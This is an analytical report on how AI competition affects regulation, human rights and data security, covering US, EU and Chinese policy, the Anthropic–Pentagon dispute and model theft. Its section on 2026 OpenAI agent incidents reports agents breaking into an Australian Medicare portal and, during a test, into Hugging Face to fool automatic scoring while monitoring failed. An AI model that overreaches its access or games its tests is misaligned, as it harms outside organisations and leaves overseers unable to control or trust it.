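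Both laws are milder than earlier proposals. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, partly because it covered large models regardless of how people used them. Hochul negotiated changes that cut New York's maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Companies had lobbied hard in both states. A governor may also worry more about a company threatening to move to Texas than about China, so some of this weakening may come from competition between American states.

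In Europe, the AI Act's bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Enforcement of the applicable rules began on 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research. The EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which affect frontier developers more directly than the high-risk duties do.

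### How strong is the link?

| Case | Did a rule become weaker? | Did decision-makers cite rivals? | Does something else explain it as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Biden's order | Yes | Only in general terms | Yes: ideology and a party promise |
| Ten-year moratorium | No, the Senate removed it | Yes, China | Yes: companies wanted uniform rules |
| Trump's order against state laws | Not directly | Yes, "adversaries" | Yes: ideology and lobbying |
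| Colorado's new law | Yes | Washington did | Yes: lawsuits and compliance costs |
| EU high-risk duties | Delayed, and other duties diluted | As "competitiveness" | Mostly: missing standards |
| AI institutes | No, but their work narrowed | The United States did | Yes: ideology and investment |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, voluntary promises | Yes, explicitly | Only in part |

The link between competition and weaker rules is strong for companies, moderate for economic competition in Europe, and weak for the arms race between states. No government case meets the whole standard. The rivalry can still do harm, because an argument can influence a decision without being its main cause. The House passed the budget bill containing the moratorium by a single vote, and the warning about China gave the moratorium's supporters a reason that sounded better than convenience for large companies.

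The standard also misses rules that nobody proposed. A legislator may never introduce a bill because they expect opponents to say it would help China, and no record will show that competition stopped it. Competition therefore probably weakens regulation more than these cases suggest, but nobody can say by how much.

Competition has least weakened rules on harms that voters can easily picture. The EU banned sexual deepfakes in the same law that delayed its duties for high-risk AI systems. In his order, Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding state child safety laws, and the FRONTIER Act would leave protections for minors in place. Rules against discrimination have fared worse, both in Colorado and in the work of the two AI institutes.

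## What happens to people's rights when states race?

Governments have used AI in ways that violated people's rights, and some cases are well documented, but rivalry between states rarely explains them. China used AI to watch people in Xinjiang and control its own population, and Israel used it to speed up targeting in its war with Hamas. Racing has had a more visible effect on the limits companies set. In 2026 the Pentagon, which calls military AI a race, told developers to stop restricting how it used their models and punished one that refused.

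### Surveillance in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, a region of western China, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits and flags people for investigation. In 2019 Human Rights Watch examined the code of the police app connected to it. The app treated people as suspicious if they used WhatsApp, used too much electricity or avoided their own front door.

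According to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published that November, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", their term for internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

The people harmed were mostly Uyghurs and other Muslims. The system invaded their privacy and singled them out by religion and ethnicity. Those held in the camps had no trial. Beijing called the leaked documents fabricated, though outside experts judged them authentic. The bulletin covers only one week, and neither source shows how often officers overruled the software.

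Beijing would very probably have built the platform even if neither the United States nor any other country had been working on AI. It began its security campaign in Xinjiang in 2014, after a series of deadly attacks, and said it was fighting terrorism and separatism.

Rivalry may matter more when governments help their companies sell surveillance tools abroad. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment counted 63 countries with AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies in 2019, and 32 with technology from American ones. Beijing may support these sales partly to gain influence, but the companies also want revenue, and the buyers have their own reasons to watch their citizens. The count also doesn't show who abused the technology.

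### Targeting in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published an account of Lavender, a system that rated how likely individual Palestinians in Gaza were to be militants. Six intelligence officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. They said some officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. They also said commanders had allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant.

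If the account is accurate, the right affected was the right to life, and the victims included men the software had wrongly marked, along with families and neighbours. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and nobody outside the military has been able to work out how many people died because of software errors.

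The officers said their own commanders pressed them to produce more targets. That pressure came from the war with Hamas, which had no comparable AI for Israel to outpace. Israel would have had the same reason to speed up even if the United States and China had been cooperating perfectly.

The US government cites a race as its reason for moving quickly on military AI. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, declared that "speed wins". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered work on AI agents for every stage of battle up to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. He also listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and set up a board that can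 waive any requirement not set by statute.

The Pentagon's directive on human judgement over the use of force is a policy, so the board could in principle waive parts of it, but the board cannot waive the law of armed conflict. Hegseth does not mention the directive. The strategy refers to "adversaries" without mentioning China. It is good evidence that a government will accept more risk because it believes it is in a race, but it is not evidence that anyone has died as a result.

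### Security exemptions in Europe

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention has a similar gap. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned software that infers people's religion or political opinions from their faces or other biometric data, but an intelligence agency can still use such software for national security without violating the Act. If the agency lends the software to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies.

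This exemption mainly affects due process, because people cannot use the Act to challenge a system it doesn't cover. It also weakens protection for privacy and equality. Nobody can name a person whom the exemption has harmed, but this is weak evidence either way, because people rarely learn that an intelligence agency's software has flagged them, and the exemption removes some of the records that might have told them. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply.

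Here too, governments would almost certainly have insisted on the exemption even without a rival. The EU's treaties have stated since 2009 that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, so the Union already had little power to regulate intelligence agencies. Fear of Russia or China may still have made governments keener to protect the exemption.

Invoking national security does not exempt governments from every rule, however. In October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a British law that let security agencies order telecoms companies to hand over everyone's traffic and location data. The court held that EU privacy law applied because the order placed a duty on companies, and that EU law prohibited such indiscriminate transfers. On the same day, the court allowed governments facing a serious threat to order companies to keep such data for a limited time.

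### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions. In his January strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract within 180 days.

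In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a separate reason for each refusal. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Promising only to obey the law would therefore leave much of people's privacy unprotected. On weapons, he wrote that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets alone. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work on making them more reliable.

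The Pentagon said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing humans from targeting decisions, Fortune (2026) reported. It objected to a supplier having a say in the matter. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department.

A serious argument supports his position. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company can abandon its limits at any time. Anthropic itself weakened its main safety promise that same month. But Congress has not written rules to cover this, so if the company gives in to pressure, nothing replaces its restriction.

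Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

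| Date in 2026 | Court | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Both | Anthropic files its cases |
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the measures |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Judges refuse to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Judges uphold the other designation, 2–1 |
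| 13 October | Appeals court, Washington | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to freedom of expression by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it due process by acting before it could respond. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, in which the Pentagon complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war. But the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Lin also noted that on 4 March, a day after the designation, a senior official had written to Amodei about a possible contract, "I think we are very close here."

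The appeals court in Washington reviewed the designation under a 2018 supply-chain security law. The majority saw the dispute as one about a contract term rather than speech (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The judges found that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

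The two accounts of the technology conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed model, but the model can still refuse a task because of how the company trained it. An army has good reason to worry about such refusals. It could also buy a different model, as Anthropic's lawyer told the judges in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). He argued that Hegseth had a duty to try less intrusive measures first. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

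By late November the appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected a rehearing because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon and its contractors may not use Claude in the military's information systems. Lin's ruling blocks Trump's ban across the rest of the government and Hegseth's order that contractors cut every tie with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

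### What the dispute harmed, and whether a race caused it

One court has found that a company's freedom of expression and right to due process were harmed, but another has rejected both claims. Others may also speak less freely. Thirty-eight people who work on AI told Lin that the measures discouraged professional debate about the technology's dangers. Anthropic argued in October that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

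The dispute began over the privacy of Americans and the lives of people whom an autonomous weapon might attack. Neither case documents the Pentagon using Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous killing. Anthropic might not know of such use, because it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or technically enforce its terms. The risk to those rights is therefore an inference from what the Pentagon asked permission to do.

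Rivalry explains the original demand fairly well. Hegseth put the "any lawful use" order in a document where he also wrote of an "AI arms race" and told his staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He had other motives too. He introduced the order under the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism", beside a complaint about diversity policies. Armed forces also dislike suppliers' restrictions even in peacetime. A government without a rival might have made the same demand, but it would have had less reason to refuse a compromise over two uses it said it did not intend.

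The punishment is harder to explain as an attempt to win the race. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and a government trying to stay ahead does not normally give up one of its best models. Officials also kept discussing Claude Mythos with the company while defending the ban in court. As Lin concluded, anger at public criticism explains these facts better. The digital rights group EFF, which supported Anthropic in court, also finds it inconsistent that the administration cut AI rules in the name of "winning" and then punished an AI company for not cooperating.

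Competition between companies also weakened Anthropic's position. Hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI. OpenAI said the agreement included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed in a memo to his staff as "safety theater". A customer with several suppliers can replace one that refuses, so a limit that a single company sets will protect people only if its competitors set the same limit or the law requires it.

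### Would a democratic lead protect rights?

Many people who care about rights want democracies to race. They argue that an authoritarian government leading in AI could watch its own people more closely, sell surveillance tools to other governments and perhaps coerce democracies. Anthropic holds a version of this view. Amodei opened his statement refusing the Pentagon by supporting the use of AI to "defeat our autocratic adversaries". He also defended chip controls as a way to keep a "democratic advantage".

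Evidence for part of this argument comes from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), in which Martin Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial recognition technology from China, above all in years of domestic unrest. They did not find the same pattern in purchases of American AI. Institutions in the buying countries tended to get worse at the same time, although governments that were already turning repressive may have sought out the technology. People in democracies also have remedies that others lack. Anthropic was able to sue the US government and win a ruling, an option that was not open to Uyghurs flagged by the police platform.

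However, an American lead does little for people in Xinjiang. In 2017, the police there flagged thousands of people a week with technology that now looks primitive, so keeping the newest models from China would not have protected them. Chip controls might slow more advanced surveillance, but the Chinese government can give its security services priority for whatever chips it has.

The argument also depends on democratic governments continuing to respect rights. Amodei himself warns that AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". A government that wins the race by removing limits on domestic surveillance gives up part of what made its lead desirable.

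How much this matters depends on the limit. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans would barely weaken the United States against China, because watching its own citizens does not improve its models or its missiles. Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, neither of Anthropic's restrictions had slowed the armed forces' adoption of its models. Restrictions on autonomous weapons could put the military at a real disadvantage, as the Pentagon fears. The case for a democratic lead therefore reasonably supports chip controls and military research, and may support some autonomous weapons, but it is a poor argument for surveillance at home.

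### Where rights law has held

Courts have stopped or limited some government uses of AI, mostly in policing. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, brought the case after cameras scanned crowds he was in. The judges found that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where, which violated his right to privacy. They also found that the force had breached its equality duty by not doing enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The ruling did not ban the technology, and the force resumed using it under tighter rules.

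In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated the privacy and freedom of expression of Nikolay Glukhin, a peaceful protester. He had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed activist, and police used facial recognition to find and arrest him. But Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights the year before the ruling, so he had little prospect of collecting the compensation the court awarded him.

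These rulings, and Lin's, came from judges independent of the government, in cases where someone knew what had happened to them and could prove it. People in another country whom a military system marks as targets are in a much weaker position. They may never learn that software was involved, the evidence is secret, and judges defer more to governments in wartime. In April the appeals court in Washington gave this last reason for leaving the designation of Anthropic in place. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

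## Does competition make data less secure?

"Data security" can mean legal protection of personal data, protection of computer systems against intruders, or protection of AI models against copying. Rivalry between states has made AI models a more attractive target. It has also given governments a reason to loosen privacy rules, although the largest such proposal, in Europe, is not yet law. The link between rivalry and intrusions is less certain. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, but it is still an inference that they did so because the company was in a hurry.

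### Privacy law in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, lets organisations use personal data only if they have a legal ground such as consent. AI developers want as much data as they can get, so a government that fears falling behind has a motive to relax privacy law. The European Commission proposed relaxing the GDPR in November 2025, in a Digital Omnibus bill separate from the one that delayed parts of the AI Act.

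The most disputed change concerned the definition of personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes, keeps the key, and sends the records to an AI company. Under the Commission's proposal, the GDPR would not cover what the company did with the records if it had no realistic way to identify the patients. The Commission wanted to align the law with a recent judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (Privacy World, 2026). Europe's privacy regulators, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, read the case law differently. They urged legislators to reject a change that "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They welcomed other parts of the bill, including more time to report data breaches.

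The Commission also proposed to recognise AI development as a potential "legitimate interest". This legal ground lets a company use personal data without consent if it needs the data and its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. Developers would still have to minimise the data they use, be open about it and respect an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. That right is hard to use because people rarely know that a developer has their data, and engineers cannot easily remove one person's data from a model after training. The bill would also allow some use of sensitive data, such as health records, for training and operating AI, according to WiredGov's *EU simplification agenda*.

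EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects to linking large-scale model development to legitimate interest. But the lawyers Daniel Sens and Hendrik Sievers (2026) conclude that the new article essentially confirms existing law. Good evidence supports their view. Regulators accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest could sometimes justify AI training, and in May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on its users' public posts.

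The member states agreed on their own version on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), but also provisions that make AI training easier, with added safeguards. The journalist Tomas Rudl titled his article on the result *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), or "More AI training, less data protection". The European Parliament must settle its position before negotiations can start. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments for its *Ranking* of the Parliament's members. By early December the Parliament had not agreed on a text, so the GDPR still applied unchanged.

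Economic rivalry, rather than fear of a rival's weapons, helped produce this bill, as it did the AI Act. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) also traces it to the Draghi report, and an Irish minister said the Council's version would "boost competitiveness and innovation". Turki reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) that the Commission went ahead without a comprehensive impact assessment. A study by the European Trade Union Institute has since found that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

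### Pooled government records

Governments hold tax, health and benefit records that private developers cannot easily collect. When agencies combine these records, AI can find patterns across the whole population, but an intruder or a dishonest official can also reach far more information at once. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from a single personnel agency.

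In March 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to share unclassified records with one another and to obtain data from state programmes that receive federal money. His stated aim was to find waste and fraud. The Washington Post reported that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team then led by Elon Musk, had already put sensitive Education Department data into AI software to look for spending to cut. That August Charles Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, alleged that DOGE staff had copied records on more than 300 million people to a cloud server without proper security oversight. The agency said it knew of no breach. But in January 2026 the Justice Department acknowledged in court that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an outside server the agency had not approved.

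These events put personal data at risk, but the AI race was not the reason for them. The government wanted to cut spending and, in related projects, to find immigrants to deport. Trump did cite "a race for global technology dominance" when he launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, a programme that pools federal scientific datasets to train AI. Much of that data, such as measurements from physics experiments, is not about people.

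### Data that crosses borders

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular chatbot in January 2025, and privacy regulators acted within weeks. Italy's regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company replied that European law did not apply to it. South Korea's regulator suspended new downloads and later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. She argued that DeepSeek had not shown that Germans' data would have equivalent protection in China, where the authorities have extensive access to companies' data.

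These regulators were enforcing ordinary privacy law, not taking sides in a race. Italy's regulator had temporarily blocked ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, in 2023. Governments such as Australia's and Taiwan's banned DeepSeek from official devices for national security reasons. Both kinds of action can protect the same person, but a privacy regulator would also act against a company from a friendly country.

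Soon after DeepSeek's app became popular, the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access one of DeepSeek's databases, which held more than a million log entries that included users' chats. Wiz did not establish why the database was open, though a small company that suddenly gained many customers may well have been moving too fast.

Fear of a rival has also produced new protection. The US Justice Department's restrictions on bulk data apply when a deal would give a buyer, supplier, employee or investor linked to China or another listed country access to data above these amounts within a year:

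| Type of data about Americans | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Fingerprints, faces and other biometrics | 1,000 people |
| Precise locations | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |
| Combinations of identifiers, such as names with device numbers | 100,000 people |

The rule bans sales by data brokers outright and allows some other deals if the company meets security requirements. It covers data even if the seller has encrypted it or removed the names, because American officials fear that rivals could use AI to identify the people anyway. On this point, the officials, who feared China, chose a wider definition than the one the European Commission proposed for the GDPR to help European companies compete.

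The protection is narrow, though, because the United States has no general federal privacy law. A broker that may not sell Americans' location data to a company in Shanghai can usually sell it to one in Chicago. China also restricts outgoing data, partly because of security rivalry, but in 2024 it exempted many smaller transfers because it was competing for foreign investment.

### Intrusions by states

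Rivalry weakens computer security most directly when governments keep software flaws secret so that their own hackers can use them. The US National Security Agency did this for years with a flaw in Microsoft Windows. After someone stole and published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, North Korean hackers used it in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. Since 2021, China has required companies to tell the government about flaws in their products within two days, which gives its security services a chance to exploit the flaws before engineers fix them.

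AI can reduce the work such attacks require. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. But the same rivalry gives governments and companies a reason to repair systems before attackers exploit them. Anthropic, for example, gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos, and the American action plan proposed a centre where companies could share warnings about AI-related threats.

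### The OpenAI agent incidents

No state ordered the most prominent AI intrusions of 2026. On 19 June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal exercise, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

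Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, said that the agent reached only aggregated statistics and that the impact was "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Marles also said that the system itself had not been compromised, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that the agent read parts of the server's internal files and settings. Three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026).

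The Hugging Face attack was much larger, involving several hundred OpenAI agents in July while the company was testing their hacking skills. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents had found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended, and that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scoring. They obtained data from the platform's servers, but personal information was not their main target.

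| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 19 June | 8–13 July |
| OpenAI identifies its agents' role | By 12 August | 20 July |
| The affected organisation learns of the attack | 10 September, in an email from OpenAI | By 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed it |
| Government or public learns of OpenAI's role | Prime minister's office on 19 September, public on 23 September | Public on 21 July |

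Services Australia waited 83 days for a warning, including four weeks after OpenAI had documented the incident. The Australian government also lost time. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tips, where nobody noticed the message until the next day, and the prime minister's office heard nothing for nine days. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, reports that the breach exposed gaps in the country's own cyber defences. Forlini's timeline of the Hugging Face case includes no notice to any government before OpenAI's public admission.

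Fortune (2026) reports that in another incident, earlier in the year, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki site, and that the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and conceded that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand", according to Calcalist.

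### Was haste the cause?

OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack points to other causes. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. The company had also given the agents problems that may have been impossible to solve, along with far more time and computing power than customers get, and the agents responded by cheating. OpenAI admitted that it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

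Haste could have caused some of this. A company under less pressure might have built better monitoring before running more than a thousand agents on hacking problems. Competition could also explain the silence, since a company that reports its own failures looks worse than rivals that don't. But carelessness, cost and fear of lawsuits would have the same effects. A message in which a manager rejected a safeguard to meet a release date, for example, would be evidence of haste, but no such message has come to light. Even if one did, the rival might be another American company rather than China.

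Part of the delay in the Medicare case also has an innocent explanation. OpenAI found the intrusion only when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs, which explains the weeks before 12 August but not the four weeks that followed.

Abiri argues that only regulation can substantially reduce breaches of this kind, and that governments remove disclosure duties and liability when they deregulate to win a race. The incidents partly support this argument, since a duty to report quickly would have shortened Australia's wait. After the Hugging Face attack, the American congressman Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure and independent safety testing, according to The National (2026). But a reporting duty would not have stopped the agents, and existing duties do not always cover such cases. Under California's law, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes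 death or injury, so the theft of health statistics would probably fall outside that part of the definition.

### Stealing and copying AI models

A trained model's weights are a file, so a thief who copies it gets the result of the training without paying for it. Running the model takes far fewer chips than the developer needed to train it. The thief can also remove the developer's safeguards.

A race makes a model's weights more valuable to steal. If a rival could build an equal model itself in six months for $1 billion, stealing the weights would save it $1 billion even without a race. If its government is also racing and would pay $500 million for every month gained, the six months add $3 billion, making the weights worth $4 billion. Export controls raise their value further, because a country that cannot buy enough chips to train a model may still have enough to run a stolen one.

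Competition raises a developer's incentive to guard its model weights less than it raises a rival's incentive to steal them. If a rival state steals the weights, the company loses customers, but any military harm falls on the whole country. Every extra security check also slows the company's researchers, which sets it back in the race.

The best-documented espionage case involved technology for building models rather than the models themselves. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files on the company's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with companies in China. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about its technology. The New York Times reported a year later that OpenAI had told its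 staff about the breach but had not told the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government.

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without breaking into its owner's systems. A developer sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a competitor does it against the owner's terms of service, often through false accounts.

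In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed some 13 million to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, so distilling Claude, or training on its answers, probably explains little of DeepSeek's success. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports chip controls, so its account calls for some caution. It argued that distillation lets Chinese developers undermine the controls, but that the controls still help because distillation also needs chips. Both points can be true, because a shortage of chips makes copied answers more attractive and also limits how many of them a developer can train on.

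Distillation doesn't expose the personal data of the original model's users, but the defences against it can reduce their privacy. Developers check customers' queries for suspicious patterns and require proof of identity. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring government identification from organisations that wanted access to some advanced models.

Fear of theft has also made laboratories more secure. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted staff access to sensitive projects, kept key systems off the internet and installed fingerprint scanners, and that it had sped up this work after suspecting DeepSeek of distilling its models. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Anthropic did not design these controls to stop a state determined to break in. RAND researchers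 had concluded in 2024 that no company could yet withstand the most capable states, and that doing so would take years and require help from governments.

### Where the evidence is strongest

The claim that competition makes data less secure is best supported for AI models, because the rival is the one trying to steal them. In the cases of privacy law and the OpenAI incidents, the government or company might have behaved the same way without a rival. Courts and companies have documented attempts to steal models, and a race clearly increases the reward for doing so. It is harder to judge whether models are less secure overall, because their owners now guard them better and a successful theft may stay secret.

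However, a stolen model most directly harms its owners, and critics of racing are usually more concerned about the public. For personal data, the evidence supports a more limited claim. Economic competition has led European governments that want to catch up to propose weaker protection, which could reduce people's privacy somewhat. In the United States, security rivalry with China has led the government to block some of the most dangerous sales of personal data, which has given Americans slightly more privacy.

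## Does racing make a country more secure?

A lead in AI can make a country safer, but leads in publicly available models now last months rather than years, and dropping safety rules is a poor way to gain a lead. Racing to build superintelligence is a much bigger gamble, and whether it is worth taking depends on how likely a disaster is, how bad coming second would be, and whether the rival would race anyway.

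### The case for racing

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. A country with such an advantage might never have to use it. Abiri cites the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who argued decades ago that a much stronger state can get what it wants without fighting, and that a weaker one would be foolish to attack it. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

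A lead could also help a country set standards for everyone else, as the Trump administration argues. Aschenbrenner hoped the United States would go further and use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime.

Advocates also think a lead gives a country time for safety work. A country twelve months ahead can spend six months testing a dangerous model and still finish first, but a country one month ahead cannot. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe and then criticise a related argument that slowing AI development could also slow safety research. On this argument, researchers may be able to learn to control powerful AI only by studying it, and may need its help with the research.

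Cheating is another danger. If two countries promise not to build superintelligence and one secretly builds it, the other may have no chance to recover. A government that fears this will not want to depend on inspectors catching the cheat in time. If the cheat is a dictatorship, its victory could spread mass surveillance and end free elections far beyond its borders.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the most dangerous period comes before AGI, when each government has to guess how far its rival has got. Similar uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962. Getting through this period quickly could be safer, and AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would interpret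 their actions. But Kreps assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through evidence such as published test results, and a race gives them reasons to hide their progress. She also estimated that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is only a few years away, as the heads of several AI companies expect, the uncertain period will be short even without a race.

### Do leads last?

Abiri criticises the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up AI rules to get ahead of its rivals. This could make the country safer only if its lead lasted, the rules would have slowed developers enough to matter, and being first added more security than hasty development removed. Abiri rejects all three premises.

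His main evidence on the first is how quickly Chinese models caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, the best American model's lead fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted almost twelve times as much private AI investment.

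These figures probably exaggerate how far China caught up. The best models were nearing the top of the MMLU scale, and two models that both score above 90 per cent cannot be more than ten points apart. Chatbot Arena votes reflect which answers people like, and that is a poor guide to whether a model can find flaws in a power station's software. The data also stop in February 2025.

Two measurements from late 2026 give the gap in months for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The research group Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

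| Measurement | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the best public closed models | About three months |
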